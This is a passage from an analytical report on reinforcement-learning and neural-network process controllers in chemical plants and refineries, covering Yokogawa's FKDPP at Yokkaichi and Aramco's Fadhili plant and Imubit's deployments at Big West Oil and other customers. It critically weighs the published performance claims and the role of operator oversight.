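From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI controlled the two valves for 840 hours, and according to JSR nobody adjusted them by hand. At their previous rate, operators would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time. Yokogawa reported that people only had to monitor the system, and that the product met its specification despite rain and snow and went to customers. JSR told the council that the AI still tended to run high, but not enough to cause a quality problem.

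Yokogawa later asked the plant's staff whether they had worried about letting an AI control a real plant. They said they had "no worries at all", because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. But during the run, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. The staff member who took the calls said they were nervous because its moves were unfamiliar. Yokogawa does not report his answer, but the operators evidently left the AI on, since the run continued for the full 35 days without a manual takeover.

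Operators could stop the controller, but some called first because they felt they needed permission. That may have been natural during a trial that both companies wanted to finish, but in an emergency, calling first would lose time.

Part of the unease may come from the way the level first rises when heat is added, which can make a correct move look like a mistake for several minutes. Staff also said that FKDPP can operate both valves at once, which a person cannot do. An operator used to changing one valve and waiting for the result would find such a move hard to judge. The staff came to see the ability to move both valves as an advantage and said that people could pick up new know-how from watching the AI.

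The controller kept the column under control for five weeks in winter, but the run could not show how it would perform in summer or after changes to the equipment. JSR told the council that it still had to find out how much equipment changes would affect the model.

### Which model came back after the shutdown

Workers modified the plant during the scheduled maintenance shutdown that followed, so it was a chance to answer JSR's question. As the previous section noted, Yokogawa's two accounts of what happened next are hard to reconcile. In 2023 Yokogawa announced that the same model could stay in use after the modifications, and Matsubara said in the announcement that the test had confirmed it could be applied "as is". But according to Yokogawa's later customer story, its engineers used ENEOS Materials' data and information about how the AI had behaved to develop a new version, which took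 over in April 2022.

METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第 4 回） 議事録* (2023), a second set of government minutes, helps to reconcile them. It records ENEOS Materials telling the same council on 17 March 2023 that the AI paused for a model replacement after the plant had restarted, but still ran for more than 95% of the year.

Most likely, the plant restarted with the old model, which worked on the modified column, and engineers then paused it and installed the new version in April. Both of Yokogawa's statements would then be true. Alternatively, the new version may have started together with the plant, and the pause may have been for another replacement later in the year. In that case, Yokogawa's 2023 statement could only mean that the old model would have been usable, unless it referred to later modifications.

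Even if the likelier sequence is correct, there is little evidence that the old model could cope with modified equipment. Its 35-day run ended on 21 February, the shutdown followed, and the new version was running before the end of April. The old model could have controlled the modified column for a few weeks at most, and Yokogawa has not published how it performed in that time.

The claim of year-round stability is better supported. Yokogawa reported stable control through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C. A version that started in April 2022 would have run through a summer and a winter by the end of March 2023, so it could have achieved this without the earlier model. The result would be less clear if engineers had replaced the model again during that period.

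The 95% figure leaves 5%, which over a full year is about 18 days. ENEOS Materials did not say whether the figure excludes time when the plant was shut. If it does, the AI was off for up to about two and a half weeks while the column was running. The minutes give the model replacement as a reason, but not how long it took or whether operators also switched the AI off at other times. Yokogawa's announcement two weeks later mentioned neither the pause nor the figure.

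### Formal adoption

On 30 March 2023, ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa announced an agreement to officially adopt FKDPP at the plant. They cited the stable level, the product quality, the lighter workload and, by their own figure, a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. They did not publish a threshold the controller had to reach or describe how ENEOS Materials decided to adopt it.

By the time of the announcement, the controller had been moving the same two valves for almost a year, and operators had been relying on it during ordinary production. The adoption mainly changed its status, giving it standing authority to operate without a continuing test to justify its use.

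The published accounts give only summary claims, though the companies probably had much more data. According to the casebook, the project also included a system to monitor the state of the process and another to measure the effect of the AI's control. Comparing a year of readings from these systems with a year of manual operation would show how much steadier the column had become.

### What the plant's staff want next

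Staff told Yokogawa that the model they use keeps the level within ±5% of its target, and that they would like to reach about ±2%. They did not say whether these figures are percentage points on the level gauge or percentages of the target. If the target were 50% on the gauge, the present band would be 45% to 55% in the first case and 47.5% to 52.5% in the second.

Yokogawa's customer story also gives no comparable band for manual operation, so the 5% is hard to interpret, especially since JSR had said that the AI ran high in places compared with its operators. The clearest gain is that the AI does the work of adjusting the valves. It is unclear whether it also holds the level more tightly than a skilled operator did.

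The staff expected a narrower band to reduce the operators' workload further, which implies that the column still took up some of their attention. They also hoped for better synthetic rubber and further energy savings. They put the current model's reliability at "100%", a strong claim that appeared in the vendor's own publicity.

Staff can go back to the previous model if a new one performs poorly. If the AI system itself fails, operators return to normal DCS operation and set the two valves by hand, which works only as long as they remember how. Kansai Electric, a power company in the same subsidy programme, told METI's compilers that it feared losing skills as routine work became automatic and was adding notes on the finer points of the job to its manuals. The accounts of Yokkaichi do not describe how operators keep in practice on valves they now rarely touch. The risk of losing this skill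 grows with time, because new operators may never have controlled the column by hand.

### The column in 2026

In the latest account, a talk at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, Sakura said that the technology had been in operation for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model. Yokogawa, the vendor, also sponsored Control Global's coverage, so the account calls for some caution. Still, Sakura works for the customer, which would bear the cost of a bad controller and would have little reason to keep one running for four years if it caused trouble.

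Four years of use are stronger evidence than the better-publicized 35-day run. In that time the column has run through several winters and summers, and Sakura said that its feed composition changed from day to day. But the report on his talk gives no running-time figure more recent than the first year's 95%. It also leaves out whether the level has reached the 2% band and how many versions of the model the plant has used. "Without problems related to the model" could mean that a single version worked for four years or that the plant replaced versions before they caused problems.

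The controller's operating record has grown, but its scope appears to have grown much less. In 2022 JSR said it would look into other processes and plants, and ENEOS Materials repeated this in 2023. Staff told Yokogawa they wanted to try FKDPP on the polymerization plant downstream, where butadiene becomes rubber, although they expected it to be difficult. One of them ran an AI workshop for younger colleagues, who suggested more areas for the controller than he had expected. But the case Sakura presented in 2026 was still the same column, and Control Global reports no second unit at Yokkaichi under FKDPP's control.

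## Several learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant

On 29 October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were directly controlling the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Each agent is a reinforcement-learning controller with its own policy, not a language-model agent.

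### Washing the gas

Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous, carbon dioxide does not burn, and both dissolve in water to form acids that corrode steel. The unit washes them out of the gas with a solution of amine, a weak base related to ammonia. The gas rises at high pressure through the falling solution in a tall vessel called the absorber. The amine reacts with the two acid gases, and the treated gas leaves at the top.

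The loaded solution, or rich amine, flows to a second column, the regenerator, where steam heats it at low pressure. This reverses the reactions and drives off the acid gases. The regenerated solution, or lean amine, then passes through a heat exchanger and a cooler, and a pump returns it to the absorber. Because the same amine keeps circulating, the main running costs are steam and the electricity for pumps and cooling fans.

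A mass balance gives the flow of amine that the unit needs:

amine flow = acid gas removed / (rich loading − lean loading)

The loading is the number of moles of acid gas that each mole of amine carries. Suppose the unit must remove 100 kilomoles of acid gas an hour, and the amine enters the absorber with a loading of 0.05 and leaves with 0.45. Each kilomole of amine picks up 0.40 kilomoles of acid gas, so the unit needs 250 kilomoles of amine an hour.

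Operators usually circulate more amine than the minimum, in case the feed suddenly contains more acid gas. Pumping the extra amine takes power, and heating it takes steam. Operators could save steam by regenerating the amine less thoroughly, but it would then return to the absorber with more acid gas in it. The treated gas meets this lean amine just before leaving the absorber, so any hydrogen sulphide left in the amine limits how clean the gas can get.

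The amine flow and the steam also interact. If an operator responds to falling purity by raising the amine flow 10%, to 275 kilomoles an hour, without changing the steam, each kilomole of amine gets 9% less steam. If this raises the lean loading from 0.05 to 0.09, each kilomole of amine picks up only 0.36 kilomoles of acid gas, and the unit can remove 99 kilomoles of acid gas an hour, slightly less than before.

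Weather affects the unit because warm amine holds less acid gas, and gas plants in dry regions often cool their amine with outside air. If a hot afternoon lowers the rich loading in the example from 0.45 to 0.40, the unit needs 286 kilomoles of amine an hour, or 14% more. If the amine is too cold, heavier hydrocarbons can condense out of the gas into the solution and make it foam. The best settings therefore change with the time of day and the season. They also change with the feed, and Engineer Live's *AI agency* lists varying feed composition and thermal effects as common difficulties for conventional control of these units.

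### What Yokogawa announced

According to Yokogawa, its engineers began by training the agents on a simulator of the plant, then evaluated their reliability and validity. They next integrated the agents with CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's DCS, to use the plant's existing safety functions. The company introduced the system in three phases, optimizing one section after another until the agents controlled the unit's core process.

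Engineer Live adds that the evaluation covered a wide range of disturbances and the agents' behaviour near their limits, but gives no source for this. It also seems to count the simulator work as the first of the three phases, followed by a rollout across parts of the unit and then integration with the DCS. That order is unlikely, because the agents could not have controlled any part of the live unit without a connection to its control system. More likely, each of the three phases extended the agents' control over the unit.

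Neither account mentions an advisory stage, though Yokogawa may have left it out of a short announcement. At Yokkaichi, the advisory stage revealed swings in level that had not shown up in the simulator or in two years of records. If the engineers at Fadhili skipped it, they had to find any such faults in simulation or in closed loop.

It is also unclear whether the agents move valves or change setpoints. The word "directly" suggests valves, and Yokogawa has elsewhere reserved the term "autonomous control" for AI that enters the manipulated variable. But PID loops usually control the amine and steam flows in such a unit, and the agents could be writing setpoints to them. The announcement's definition of autonomous control AI fits either arrangement, since it mentions only working out the best control method and coping, to some extent, with unfamiliar situations.

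It is also unclear whether the agents had standing authority. Yokogawa announced their "commissioning", which normally means putting equipment into service. In a Chemical Processing podcast published six weeks later, Yokogawa's consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan called the project a "POC", or proof of concept. The agents were evidently running in closed loop, but Yokogawa has not announced a formal adoption like the one at Yokkaichi.

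### How the agents might work together

Yokogawa's announcement does not give the number of agents, the equipment each one controls or the method of coordination. Gopalakrishnan told Chemical Processing that the agents were "complementing each other" and later that they were "working independently". Both could be true if each agent follows its own policy and engineers designed the policies to fit together. He also said Yokogawa was beginning to look at AI systems that "will start talking to each other", which suggests that the Fadhili agents may not exchange messages.

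The "several" agents may not be separate controllers. FKDPP handles each valve separately within a single controller, so Yokogawa could be calling those parts agents. But the agents were introduced in phases, which makes it more likely that they are separate controllers for different sections, such as the absorber and the regenerator.

Separate controllers can interfere with each other. If the gas purity drops, one agent may add amine while another adds steam. The gas becomes cleaner than necessary, both agents cut back, and the purity drops again. Delays make this worse, because extra steam improves the purity only after the better-regenerated amine returns to the absorber.

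One remedy is to reward every agent for the performance of the whole unit. If the agent that sets the amine flow is rewarded only for purity and pump power, it isn't penalized for flows that waste steam in the regenerator. Including the unit's total steam use in its reward would penalize those flows. But the reward would then also depend on the other agents' moves, which makes it harder for each agent to learn which of its own moves helped.

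Engineers could also train the agents one at a time. They might train the regenerator's agent first, freeze its policy, and then train the absorber's agent on a simulator in which the regenerator's agent is already running. This would suit a phased introduction. But the regenerator's agent would have learned while PID loops or operators ran the absorber, and a new agent there would change the amine flow it has to handle. Engineers would need to retest the regenerator's agent and perhaps retrain it.

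Both methods need a simulator that correctly represents how the sections affect each other. Yokogawa usually builds its simulators from a plant's operating records. If Fadhili's operators always raised amine and steam together, those records would contain little information about the effect of changing only one, which is what separate agents would do. A simulator based on the unit's design, like the one at Yokkaichi, would avoid this problem, but Yokogawa has not published which kind it used at Fadhili.

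### The reported savings

Yokogawa reported "initial results" of 10% to 15% less amine and steam, around 5% less power, better process stability and far fewer manual interventions, despite changes in ambient conditions. It gave no numbers for stability or interventions. It said a detailed evaluation was still under way, and it did not say what the baseline was, how long the comparison lasted or who made the measurements.

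"Amine usage" most likely means the circulation rate, since the unit reuses its amine and needs only small top-ups to replace losses. The three figures are consistent under that interpretation. Much of the steam heats the circulating solution, so cutting the flow by an eighth could cut steam use by a similar share. Pump power would also fall by roughly an eighth if the pressure stayed the same. That would cut total power use by 5% if the pumps used about 40% of the electricity in the comparison.

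The most likely explanation is that the unit used to circulate more amine than it needed. Operators could have saved some of this by lowering the amine flow themselves, but they would have had less protection against changes in the feed. The agents would help by responding to such changes quickly enough to make a smaller margin safe. To separate the effect of the lower flow from that of the faster response, the evaluation would have to compare the agents with a well-tuned conventional control scheme as well as with the old settings.

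The announcement also omits the purity of the treated gas and the amount of acid gas removed. An operator can save amine and steam by letting more hydrogen sulphide through, or can appear to save them when the plant is treating less gas. The gas presumably still met its specification, because the plant could not otherwise sell it, but it may have been cleaner than necessary before and closer to the limit afterwards, which would be a legitimate saving. In the worked example, a hot afternoon alone raised the amine requirement by 14%, about as much as the reported saving, so comparing a summer baseline with a winter test could also produce a similar figure without any improvement in control.

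Khalid Al Qahtani, an Aramco senior vice president, called the deployment an "important milestone" in Yokogawa's announcement and said that Aramco was exploring further adoption, but he gave no figures. Yokogawa's chief executive, Kunimasa Shigeno, said that the results had "already exceeded expectations" but did not say what the expectations were.

More than a year later, on 23 November, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) repeated the initial figures and still called them preliminary. This is weak evidence about the state of the evaluation, because the French site publishes AI-written summaries without a human reading them first, and this one may simply reflect the 2025 announcement. But a regional list of Yokogawa's 2026 press releases, up to 17 November, includes no follow-up on Fadhili either. Waters's *Yokogawa showcases AI-enabled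 autonomous technologies at ADIPEC*, which covered the company's exhibit at a Gulf energy fair later that month, reported a new Yokogawa centre for AI, robotics and cybersecurity in the region but no results from the plant. The companies may have presented the evaluation elsewhere or kept it private.

Aramco's general approach to AI is better documented. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) says the company lets agents act autonomously within guardrails that include keeping a human in the loop. At Fadhili, keeping a human in the loop could mean anything from having an operator watch a screen to having one approve certain moves.

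### From two valves to a gas unit

The Yokkaichi controller moves two valves on one column, mainly to hold one level. The Fadhili agents work on a unit in which two columns share a circulating liquid, so a mistake in the regenerator affects the absorber, which then affects the regenerator in turn. Mistakes at Fadhili are also more serious, because gas with too much hydrogen sulphide can endanger people and corrode equipment downstream, whereas off-specification butadiene can go through purification again.

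Testing becomes harder because operators may switch off one agent and leave the others running. Three agents have eight on/off combinations, and each agent has to behave acceptably in the four where it is on. Replacing one agent's policy with a newer version can also disrupt the others, even if the new version performs better by itself. Operators who have to take over the whole unit at once will have more to do than those at Yokkaichi.

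Yokkaichi showed that an FKDPP policy trained on a simulator could work with a Yokogawa DCS and control real equipment for years, through large changes in outdoor temperature. Some of the physics also applies at Fadhili, because an amine regenerator is a column with a reboiler. But Yokkaichi had only one controller, so it provides no evidence about coordination between controllers. Its 40% steam saving does not help predict the saving at Fadhili either, because it came from a different process and was measured against manual control.

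### Edge controllers and other sites

Yokogawa also sells FKDPP for much smaller jobs. According to Le Fil IA, Yokogawa launched its FKDPP service for the e-RT3 Plus, an industrial edge controller, on 27 February 2023. The standard package handles one input and one output, far too few for a unit like Fadhili's.

In an earlier demonstration, Yokogawa and the mobile operator NTT DOCOMO ran FKDPP in the cloud and used the same device, an e-RT3 Plus, to relay sensor readings and valve commands over a mobile network (Yokogawa, 2022). With 5G, the system could complete a control cycle in as little as 0.2 seconds and overshot its target less than with 4G. The companies concluded that 5G was suitable for controlling actual plants remotely, but they had tested it only on water levels in a three-tank training rig. A real plant would also need a safe response to a lost connection, and the companies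 did not report testing one.

For larger plants, Donepudi and colleagues describe a separate computer, the Control AI Station, which exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a common standard for industrial communication. Fadhili probably uses a similar arrangement, since Yokogawa only later built the technology into the DCS. In *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), Yokogawa announced a version of the DCS with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA, an "AI control block" runs an FKDPP model on the same controller as the PID loops, and operators monitor it from their usual screens. This could make FKDPP easier to install at plants that already use CENTUM, though each plant would still have to train and test its own policy.

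In the accounts cited here, Yokogawa and its staff name only two plants that run FKDPP in closed loop, Yokkaichi and Fadhili. In a June 2025 release, reproduced by Gas Processing News as *Yokogawa releases next generation of CENTUM VP integrated production control system* (2025), the company cited one chemical plant that had officially adopted the technology. Gopalakrishnan told Chemical Processing about a trial at an unnamed Japanese craft brewer that shortened fermentation from 336 hours to 240, but he did not say whether the AI controlled the temperature itself or advised the brewers. Donepudi and colleagues mention three-phase separators, which split oil, gas and water, only as an application under exploration.

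## Imubit's neural optimizers in refineries

Imubit, a Houston-based company founded in 2016, calls its product Deep Learning Process Control. The software works a level above the controller at Yokkaichi, sending setpoints to the refinery's existing APC or DCS instead of setting valve openings itself. Imubit trains a neural network on a unit's operating records and then uses it as the simulator for training the controller, whereas Yokogawa's engineers modelled the butadiene column from its design data.

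### The cracking unit

The fluid catalytic cracker, one of the most profitable units in a refinery, turns heavy gas oil into gasoline, liquefied petroleum gas and light olefins. In a vertical pipe called the riser, hot powdered catalyst breaks the large oil molecules into smaller ones. The reaction leaves a carbon deposit called coke on the catalyst. The catalyst flows to a second vessel, the regenerator, where air burns off the coke. The burning reheats the catalyst, which then returns to the riser.

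Because the burning coke supplies the heat for cracking, a change in one vessel soon affects the other. A higher reaction temperature converts more of the oil but also tends to leave more coke. Burning the extra coke heats the regenerator, which changes how much catalyst the riser needs.

Operators mainly choose the reaction temperature, the feed rate and the amount of residue, the heaviest part of the crude oil, to mix into the feed. Several limits restrict these choices:

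| Limit | What pushes the unit towards it |
|---|---|
| Regenerator temperature | More residue in the feed, which leaves more coke to burn |
| Air supply and carbon monoxide emissions | More coke to burn |
| Capacity of the wet gas compressor, which handles the light gases | A higher reaction temperature or more feed, both of which make more gas |
| Pressure difference across the slide valves that meter the catalyst | Faster catalyst circulation |

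*FCC unit yield improvement with artificial intelligence* (Hwang and Mukund, 2022) describes how one refiner ran such a unit before it used Imubit's software. The cracker processed 90,000 to 105,000 barrels a day and was fouling unusually fast. Every week, planners ran a linear program, a simplified economic model of the refinery, and usually chose more feed over more conversion. Operators then slowly raised the feed limit in the APC, which maximized the total feed, added residue until the regenerator reached its temperature limit, and adjusted the reaction temperature to stay within the slide-valve and compressor limits.

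Hwang and Mukund, who both work for Imubit, argue that this division of labour loses money. The planners' model includes the value of each product but not enough detail about the equipment limits. The APC accounts for those limits without considering what the products are worth. Suppose the compressor has room for the gas from either 1,000 more barrels of feed a day or 2 °C more reaction temperature. If each extra barrel earns $6, the feed is worth $6,000 a day. If the higher temperature turns another 200 barrels a day of cheap oil into gasoline worth $40 a barrel more, it is worth $8,000. When that price gap falls to $25, the higher temperature is worth only $5,000 and the feed becomes the better choice, but a weekly plan may not reflect the change for days.

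The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a refinery needs a neural network, because the refiner could also have updated its plan daily or given its APC better price information. Hwang and Mukund say that closed-loop neural networks have improved cracking yields "via direct control", but they do not name the refiner, so no customer statement confirms that this unit ran in closed loop.

### From laboratory samples to a model of the unit

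Refineries measure many product qualities only in the laboratory, a few times a day, which is too infrequent for a controller that changes setpoints every minute. Imubit therefore begins by building inferentials, which estimate a slow measurement from fast ones such as temperatures and flows.

The most detailed public description of the method is *Controller training based on historical data* (Cohen and Cohen, 2021), a patent assigned to Imubit. It covers many variants, and the commercial product may not use all of them. In one variant, a machine-learning program compares each laboratory result with the 10 to 20 sets of sensor readings taken around the same time, then uses the relation it finds to fill in laboratory values between samples.

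Inferentials can be useful even without a controller. Big West Oil, which runs a refinery in Utah, uses its inferentials during start-ups to decide when a product is good enough for the finished-product tanks. This avoids hours of reprocessing good product, according to *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond*, a 2025 article in the refining magazine PTQ by Travis Legrande of Big West and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit.

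The next step is to train the predictor, a neural network that simulates the plant. Its inputs are recent setpoints, the measurements that respond to them, and disturbances the controller can't change, such as feed temperature. It predicts the measurements one time step later. A year of readings taken every 15 seconds provides more than two million training examples.

To look further ahead, the predictor has to use its own predictions as inputs. A two-hour forecast in one-minute steps takes 120 steps. If each step adds 0.01 °C to the predicted temperature's error, the forecast ends 1.2 °C too high. Cohen and Cohen reduce this problem during training by letting the predictor run through a whole sequence on its own outputs before correcting it against the records.

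They also describe a predictor that gives probabilities for a range of outcomes, and another in which engineers replace part of the network with a formula for a relation they already understand. Imubit says that first principles guide its models, and it may partly mean such formulas. Engineers can also check the finished model's relations against known physics, according to Imubit's *Software from the Leaders in Closed Loop AI Optimization*.

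### Training the controller

The controller is a second neural network that takes in recent readings, targets and prices and outputs the next setpoints. Cohen and Cohen train it in episodes, which often start from a situation in the plant's records. At each step, the controller outputs setpoints and the predictor calculates how the unit would respond. This repeats for ten to more than a thousand steps. A reward function scores the episode, and the training program adjusts the controller to raise the score. The simplest way is to make small random changes to the network, rerun the episode, and keep the changes that score better.

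The patent includes an example of a reward:

R = Σₖ [ −β₁ × max{pressure − bound, 0} − β₂ × |quality − goal| + β₃ × flow × price ]

The sum runs over the time steps k, and the user sets the weights β between 0 and 1. The pressure term subtracts points only when the pressure exceeds its bound. The quality term subtracts points when quality is above or below its goal, and the last term adds the value of the product.

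Imubit's case studies describe the objectives of its refinery controllers only in words. A generic version for a cracker, which is not Imubit's own formula, would be:

J = Σₖ [ product value − feed cost − energy cost − Σⱼ wⱼ × max{yⱼ − Lⱼ, 0} ]

Here yⱼ is a measurement such as the regenerator temperature, Lⱼ is its limit, and wⱼ is the charge for exceeding the limit by one unit. If the charge is $500 a minute per degree, a move that earns an extra $300 a minute loses money when it takes the regenerator 1 °C over the limit, but makes money at half a degree over, where the charge is $250. Engineers can prevent such violations by raising the charge or setting the limit below the equipment's actual limit. Cohen and Cohen also describe fixed ranges that the controller's setpoints cannot leave.

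The controller's inputs include prices, which the training program can vary at random within a range the user considers possible. A refinery can then enter new prices without retraining the controller. If prices move outside that range, the controller will be operating in conditions it was not trained for.

Conventional model predictive control searches for the best series of moves at every cycle. Imubit does most of this searching in advance, during training, so the trained controller only has to calculate its outputs from its inputs. This makes it practical to use a large nonlinear model and still send new setpoints every minute. However, the controller can respond to a new limit only if that limit is one of its inputs, whereas in conventional model predictive control engineers can add the limit to the calculation directly.

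A network diagram in *AI Platform for Industrial Coordinated Operating Strategies* (Tan, 2026) shows that the finished controller runs on computers at the refinery and exchanges data with the DCS over OPC. PTQ describes this system as fully isolated from the cloud, where engineers keep an offline copy for testing "what-if" scenarios. The controller probably does not learn as it runs, since Cohen and Cohen describe periodic updates with newer data, at intervals that could range from hours to more than a year.

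### What the operating records leave out

A model trained on operating records can be accurate about how people have run a unit but wrong about what would happen if they ran it differently, partly because the records may contain few deliberate changes. Buenemann's *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper* describes a refinery where operators changed the cracker's reaction temperature only about once a week. A year of 15-second readings would contain more than two million rows but only about 50 deliberate changes to the setting the controller was supposed to optimize.

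PTQ acknowledges that if setpoints have stayed the same for a unit's whole recorded life, the model "will fail to learn the full extent of potential process relationships". Data storage can make this worse, because plant databases often save space by discarding readings that have hardly changed, which can erase the small movements a model needs. Big West found that its records had this fault and had to change how it stored data before the project could go ahead. Imubit, however, tells prospective customers that perfectly clean data are not a prerequisite and that plants can start with the history they have.

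Records of a plant under control also mix up the effects of moves with the reasons for making them, as in the earlier example of operators who add steam when the level is high. On the cracker, the APC lowers the reaction temperature when the compressor nears its limit. For example, a feed change might add 10 points to the compressor load, and the APC might remove 8 of them by lowering the temperature by 8 °C. The records would then show the temperature falling by 8 °C while the load rises by 2 points. A model that leaves out the feed could predict that cooling the reaction raises the load, when it actually lowers it.

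Including the feed as an input would solve this if the refinery measured the relevant property. But Hwang and Mukund list catalyst activity and equipment fouling among the cracker's unmeasured disturbances. Operators may respond to signs of both, and the data would then include their responses but not the causes.

Cohen and Cohen suggest setting aside 10% or 20% of the data to test the predictor on records it did not see in training. This is only a partial check, because the reserved data come from the same plant, run in the same way. A predictor can pass the test and still be wrong about moves the operators never tried. Reinforcement learning increases this risk because the training program searches for whatever scores best on the predictor. If the predictor wrongly shows a profit under unfamiliar operating conditions, the controller will learn to move the plant toward them.

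Imubit advertises a controller trained to the equivalent of more than 10,000 years of operator experience, and PTQ says that it learns from hypothetical scenarios as well as recorded ones. But the predictor calculates the outcome of every hypothetical scenario from what it learned from a few years of real operation. The extra simulated years can make the controller better at exploiting the predictor, but they add no new information about the plant.

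Imubit relies mainly on a long and varied operating history to keep its models from learning wrong relations. PTQ recommends many years of data covering different feeds, operating modes and economic conditions, because a refinery changes its setpoints when its incentives change. At Big West, senior operators also checked the model's predictions. Before closed-loop operation, engineers can replay past periods to see which moves the controller would have made, according to Imubit's *Deep Learning Process control*. These measures should catch plainly wrong relations, such as the compressor load rising as the reaction cools, but they are less likely to catch a relation with the right direction and the wrong size.

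APC engineers traditionally fill gaps in the plant's records with a step test, in which they change one setpoint and record the response. The test takes staff time and reduces production somewhat, and Imubit's *Customers and results* presents avoiding plantwide step tests as a benefit of its method. A few small tests of the settings that rarely moved would still fill the gaps most directly. Closed-loop operation also fills some of them, since the controller makes many small moves and the plant records the responses.

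### From advice to closed loop

Imubit usually starts its controller in advisory mode. The company says this builds trust and reveals unusual situations that the model still has to learn. Once the operators are confident in the controller, it starts writing setpoints itself.

Imubit's *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* calls advisory mode a "way-station on the path to closed loop", a view that suits Imubit commercially. Tan's slides give an invented example of a heater, in which good advice is worth $1 million and closed-loop control adds another $2 million. Some customers start with advisory mode without committing to closed loop. In April 2026 the German chemical company Evonik began an advisory pilot in Singapore to learn more about the life of its catalyst. Imubit (2026) describes the pilot as an evaluation and says any decision about deployment will follow a review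 of the results. Evonik and Imubit also planned to establish performance baselines during the pilot, which should make any later claim of improvement easier to check.

Neither Imubit nor its customers have published a fixed set of tests that a controller must pass before it can close the loop. According to Imubit's *Oil Refinery Unifies Operation Teams with Data-first AI*, one unnamed refinery took seven months from the start of a project to closed-loop control of its reformer, a unit that raises the octane of gasoline components. Each group of refinery staff involved spent about two hours a week on the project.

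After the change, operators can still narrow the controller's limits at any time or switch it off. If an operator fixes one setpoint, the controller that Cohen and Cohen describe adjusts the others to compensate. Buenemann says that whether operators switch the controller off depends on whether they trust its moves. PTQ therefore advises refineries to build the deepest trust with operators.

At Big West, the team began with a fairly simple model of a single column. Operators could follow the reasons for its moves, and they saw the column run better within a day or two. Starting with an easy case is a sensible way to win operators' trust, but that trust may not be a good guide to a more complicated controller.

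A controller that is switched off half the time can deliver only about half its potential gain. PTQ says that Big West has sustained "high application engagement", but it does not give the share of time that the controllers have been on, a figure that ENEOS Materials did give for Yokkaichi.

### Three controllers at Big West Oil

Big West's refinery in North Salt Lake City can process 36,000 barrels of crude oil a day. It is the best documented of Imubit's refinery customers because the PTQ article gives baselines and has an author from the refinery. Buenemann's case study describes closed-loop controllers on three units. It no longer names the refinery, but Buenemann identified it as Big West in an earlier version.

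The project started with the debutanizer, the column that separates light olefins from the cracker's gasoline. The column was too small and ran close to flooding, the point at which rising vapour stops the liquid from draining. Whenever it reached this limit, the refinery had to reduce conversion in the cracker. Operators would adjust one setting and wait a few hours for the result before making the next change. The controller instead adjusts the heat at the base and the temperature near the top together, continuously and in small steps.

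According to PTQ, the debutanizer's throughput rose by 2% compared with manual operation, which varied between operators. PTQ does not give the length of the comparison or the feed conditions. A 2% gain is believable for a column that used to flood unpredictably, but a well-designed conventional controller might have achieved some of it.

After watching the controller, Big West's operators realized that several small simultaneous adjustments worked better than one large step followed by a wait. They began using this approach on other units that had no AI controller. This suggests that part of the gain came from a better way of running the column, which people could at least partly copy.

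The second controller runs the diesel stripper, which removes light naphtha from the diesel. Naphtha left in the diesel lowers its flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, and the refinery cannot sell diesel with a flash point below the specification. The laboratory measured the flash point three or four times a day, but imprecisely. Because of this uncertainty and frequent flooding, the refinery kept the flash point 5 to 10 °F above the specification, which meant removing naphtha that it could have sold as diesel.

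PTQ reports that the refinery cut this excess by about 4 to 5 °F, or a little under 3 °C. Much of the reduction came from the flash-point inferential. PTQ says its accurate predictions gave staff the confidence to lower the target themselves, step by step. The controller helped by reducing the variation around that target. An inferential with a conventional control loop might have delivered part of the same saving, but Big West has not published a comparison that separates the two effects.

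Published accounts differ on what this controller adjusts. PTQ lists the temperatures at the top of the stripper and in the stream returning from the reboiler, while Buenemann lists the reflux and reboiler rates. Both could be right if the controller writes temperature setpoints and lower-level loops then change the flows.

The third controller adjusts the cracker's reaction temperature, which operators used to change about once a week. It makes small, continuous moves to maximize product value and stays close to the limits of the downstream equipment. Buenemann reports that the yield of liquid products improved over the baseline but gives no figure. The gain later slowed when changes at the crude distillation tower altered the cracker's feed. The team retrained the model on data from the new feed, and Buenemann concludes that a model "learns the feed it has seen".

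At Big West, a lasting change in the feed reduced the benefit of Imubit's controller. This is useful evidence because vendors rarely advertise a controller's decline. It also qualifies Imubit's argument against conventional APC, which is that linear models become less accurate as conditions change while a neural model stays accurate across different feeds and catalyst ages. A neural model can cover a wider range of conditions than a linear one, but outside that range it still needs new data and more work from engineers.

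### Preem and other customers

Preem, Sweden's largest fuel company, is a much less certain case. On 19 February 2025, Imubit announced a partnership to optimize the cracker at Preem's Lysekil refinery in closed loop. Digital Refining's *Preem selects closed Loop AIO technology from Imubit* (2025) describes the benefits in the future tense, saying the software "will enable" the refinery to maximize the cracker's efficiency, and reports that the companies anticipated lower emissions and fuel use. Erika Wikström, Preem's senior vice president of technology, said working with Imubit allowed the company to use advanced AI, but she did not say that a controller was running.

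Imubit's customer page still lists an aim for Preem's Lysekil refinery instead of a result. It marks the entries for two other companies "closed loop", but not Preem's. The controller may be running without an announcement, but neither Imubit nor Preem has confirmed it in these statements.

One of the marked entries is for the cracker of MOL Group, a Central European oil and gas company. Imubit says its optimizer there combines the planners' priorities with the plant's limits and works with the existing APC. According to the page, Omar Péter Hamadi of MOL presented the case in October 2026, so the customer has discussed the project publicly. The entry gives the project's aim but no measured gain.

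The other marked entry is for Oxbow, which heats petroleum coke in rotary kilns to purify it. It lists 1% to 3% more yield, 15% to 30% less natural gas use and 20% to 30% less process variation. The quotation from Oxbow's Kris Kissel-Weir is about young engineers gaining experience sooner and does not mention these figures.

Kyle Kuchta, a senior director at the American refiner Delek US, says in Imubit's *Customer Success Stories* that Delek sees "millions of dollars of additional margin capture" a year. He does not name the refinery units, give a baseline or a more exact sum, or say which of the models run in closed loop.

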